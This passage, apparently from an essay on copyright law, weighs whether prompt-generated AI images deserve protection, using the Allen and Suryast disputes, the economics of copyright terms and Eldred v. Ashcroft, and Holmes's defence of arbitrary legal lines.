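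The U.S. Copyright Office replies that it doesn't object to chance itself. The randomness in Midjourney's images matters only because it shows how much of the expression didn't come from the prompt. If one prompt for a green owl-shaped pitcher produces twelve different pitchers, the person who typed it can't have determined their shapes. The example of the engraver startled by a clap of thunder doesn't support Allen's claim, the Office says, because the engraver made the mark himself, while Allen wants to adopt a picture he didn't make. Even Allen accepts that picking up a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

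This is a good answer for Allen's picture. The tourist decided where to stand and when to press the button, and those decisions determined what is in the photograph. But the answer doesn't refute Friedmann's charge, because in practice the Office treats photographers differently from applicants who use AI. It asked Allen for his prompts, his settings and the original output. It doesn't ask photographers whether the phone chose the focus and exposure, or whether they took 600 frames in a burst and kept one. Some photographers might do badly if they were questioned as Allen was.

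Friedmann's point about detail is also stronger than the Office allows. Someone could write a 5,000-word prompt specifying every object in a room. The Office answers that any description leaves gaps, and that Midjourney fills them at random. But a screenplay leaves gaps too, and a film that follows it closely still contains the writer's expression. The Office already protects a drawing that remains recognisable in the AI's output. It isn't clear why it should treat a long, original description differently if a viewer could recognise it just as easily.

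The Office has also limited its argument to the tools of 2022, noting that newer models, which can edit an image in response to plain instructions, are not at issue in Allen's case. A user who can type "move the lamp to the left" and get exactly that has much more control than Allen had, even using only prompts, so a rule that prompts never count toward authorship would already be out of date.

Friedmann agrees with the Office that AI images should go unprotected, but for a different reason. He proposes openly applying one standard to human works and another to AI-assisted ones, to favour human authors and slow the dilution of human culture. This would be more candid than the present position, if Friedmann has described it correctly. It would also replace the question of who made a work with the question of which creators society wants to support, which Congress would be better suited to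 answer than the Copyright Office.

### Copyright terms and lines that have to fall somewhere

The length of copyright shows how a line can be arbitrary without being unjustified. Suppose a novel earns $7,000 at the end of every year for ever. To someone who discounts future income at 7% a year, a perpetual right to that income is worth $100,000 today. Shorter rights are worth:

| Length of right | Value today | Share of a perpetual right |
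|---|---|---|
| 14 years | $61,200 | 61% |
| 28 years | $85,000 | 85% |
| 80 years | $99,554 | 99.55% |
| 100 years | $99,885 | 99.88% |

The difference between a copyright term of 14 years and one of 28 is large enough to change some authors' decisions. Between 27 and 28 years, the difference is about $1,050, and nobody could show that one term is right and the other wrong. A legislature has good reasons to choose a term somewhere in this range but no good reason to prefer a particular number. It still has to pick one, because authors and publishers need to know when the copyright ends.

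Extending the term from 80 years to 100 adds $331, or about 0.33%. Congress made roughly this change in 1998, when it extended copyright from the author's life plus 50 years to life plus 70. For an author who lives 30 years after publication, that raises the term from 80 years to 100. Real books gain less than this example suggests, since most stop selling long before the added years begin.

Eric Eldred, who published old books online, challenged the extension in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*. Seventeen economists supported him with a brief that made this calculation, including Kenneth Arrow, Ronald Coase and Milton Friedman, who often disagreed about the role of government. They argued that the extension gave new authors almost no extra incentive to write, and that applying it to existing books gave none. It would also restrict readers and later authors for another twenty years.

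The Supreme Court upheld the extension in 2003, seven to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that Congress could match European terms and that judges shouldn't second-guess its policy, even if it was unwise. Justice Stephen Breyer, who in 1970 had doubted the need for copyright, relied on the economists' figures in his dissent. The ruling shows that Congress had the power to extend copyright, but it doesn't refute the economists.

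The better defence of extending old copyrights is that it treats authors alike. If Congress had lengthened the term only for new books, a novelist who published the day before the law took effect would have had twenty years less protection than one who published the day after. Congress could have avoided that unfairness with fewer drawbacks, though, by leaving both terms unchanged.

Holmes gave the classic defence of line-drawing in law in his dissent in *Louisville Gas v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed mortgages that ran for five years or more but not shorter ones, and the majority struck the tax down as discriminatory. Holmes wrote that the law has to separate night from day and childhood from maturity, and that any line it draws could be moved slightly and work nearly as well. He thought judges should therefore accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable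 mark."

Holmes's argument depends on having clear cases at both ends, such as the novelist who writes every sentence and the person who asked for the lighthouse story. If a law required people to write at least a third of a book's sentences themselves, it would be silly to object that 32% is nearly as much. But the argument can't show that the law should measure sentences rather than money spent or hours worked, because the reason for choosing a measure has to come from the law's purpose.

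A legislature can also avoid choosing a number. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature sets the limit in advance. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a judge decides afterwards what was excessive. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are usually better for situations that come up often and don't vary much.

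The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year, which is a reason to want a fixed rule. But people use AI in very different ways and the tools change every few months, so there is also a case for a flexible standard. The Office combines the two, saying that every case depends on its facts but that prompts alone aren't enough. IP & Media Law Updates reports that critics think the Office is applying a blanket rule while claiming to decide case by case.

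### When arbitrariness is a fault

A legal line is a mistake if the cases it separates don't differ in any way that matters to the law's purpose. A character called Tung Tung Sahur, an Indonesian drum with a face and a baseball bat, is at the centre of a lawsuit over a popular video game. His creator made him in 15 minutes with seven prompts, according to WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026). A lawyer on the creator's side points out that a drawing made in 30 seconds could be copyrighted.

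On the incentive view, the lawyer has a point. Neither work needed much encouragement, so the view gives no reason to protect the drawing but not the character. Protecting neither would be just as consistent. The personality view does distinguish them, because whoever drew the picture determined every line of it. Whether the distinction is arbitrary therefore depends on what copyright is for, and it is hard to reconcile with the incentive purpose that American courts name. British law has a similar problem, since it protects AI-generated recordings but might soon leave AI-generated text unprotected.

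Ankit Sahni's case looks like another arbitrary split. He photographed a sunset, had an AI tool redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and chose how strongly to apply the style. The Office refused to register the result, *Suryast*, because it couldn't separate his contribution from the machine's. He sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates suggests his facts may be better than Allen's, since he started with his own photograph and it remains visible in the result. The refusal may matter less than it seems, because he probably still owns the copyright in the photograph, and anyone who copies *Suryast* would copy part of the photograph too.

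A sensible line can also fail in practice if it relies on applicants to report their own AI use, as the present system does. Allen and Kashtanova were denied protection for their images because they had talked publicly about using Midjourney. If they hadn't, both would probably have full registrations, and American courts presume that a registered copyright is valid. The system therefore rewards applicants who don't report their AI use.

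Software can detect some AI-generated text. Friedmann recalls that OpenAI said in January 2023 that it could identify such text and admitted in July that it couldn't. Detectors have since improved, and the one used in the study of Amazon ebooks found almost no AI text in books from before 2023. But even a small error rate matters at the Copyright Office. If 400,000 of its yearly applications were for purely human works and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, 4,000 honest applicants would have to prove that they hadn't used AI. Detectors also can't determine who chose the expression. A novelist might write a full draft and have a chatbot smooth every sentence, and the result could look much like a story the chatbot had invented.

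Friedmann proposes that AI companies give the Office a database of everything their systems produce, and that AI output get no protection until one exists. This might catch people who submit raw output from a large commercial service. It would miss anything made with a model on someone's own computer, and many customers wouldn't want their unpublished work on file with the government. The Chinese approach of asking claimants for records burdens everyone else less, but claimants could fake those records, for example by generating sketches for a painting that was itself generated.

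The line between human and AI authorship can be useful even with imperfect enforcement. Applicants who knowingly hide AI material risk losing their registration when they try to use it, and anyone they sue can demand their drafts and chat logs. The line therefore works best in disputes over valuable works, where someone can afford to investigate. It does little to help a teacher or small publisher who only wants to reuse a picture.

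Finally, a human authorship requirement does little if people can meet it at almost no cost. A company with 10,000 generated images could pay someone $15 an hour to spend a minute altering each one, which would cost $2,500, or 25 cents an image. If one alteration earned a copyright in the whole picture, the company could get copyright in all of them for that price. Under the American rule it would hold copyright only in the alterations, so it would gain much less, although alterations that are hard to spot can still deter copiers.

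Owners can also turn to trademark law. The company that represents Tung Tung Sahur's creator has not tried to register a US copyright and is instead suing the game's maker for trademark infringement. Mark McKenna, a law professor quoted by WNYC, calls this a misuse of trademark law, which exists to help customers know where goods come from. Trademarks can last as long as their owners use them, so if such claims succeed, one company could control a character without copyright protection indefinitely.

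### Whether a natural right can depend on a convention

Believers in natural rights may object to this way of thinking. If people own what they make, their right to it exists before any law, and a law can't take it away merely because they fell just short of a number somebody chose. On the incentive view, wrongly refusing one copyright does little harm if the rule works well overall, but on the natural-rights view it wrongs a particular person.

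The usual reply is that a natural right can be real without having exact boundaries. Thomas Aquinas held that natural law requires the punishment of wrongdoers but leaves the penalty to legislators. Locke, who thought property came before government, also wrote that under governments "the laws regulate the right of property." Children have a natural claim to run their own lives once they are mature enough. They mature at different ages, but a country that sets the age at 18 doesn't deny the right.

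This reply works only where moral considerations don't settle the answer. A legislature that fixed the age of adulthood at 40 would violate the right rather than make it precise. Similarly, a believer in natural rights could accept almost any rule for a chapter that a novelist and a chatbot wrote together, but not a rule that denied the novelist copyright in the chapters she wrote alone.

Splitting the rights within a work also makes the objection less serious. If the law gives someone who wrote 32% of a book's sentences the rights to those sentences, they don't lose everything by falling below a threshold. The Copyright Office offered Allen something similar when it invited him to register his Photoshop changes. That was all he was owed if he determined nothing else in the picture. But if his 624 rounds of prompting count as labour in Locke's sense, he was owed more, and the Office couldn't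 justify its refusal by saying that a line has to fall somewhere.
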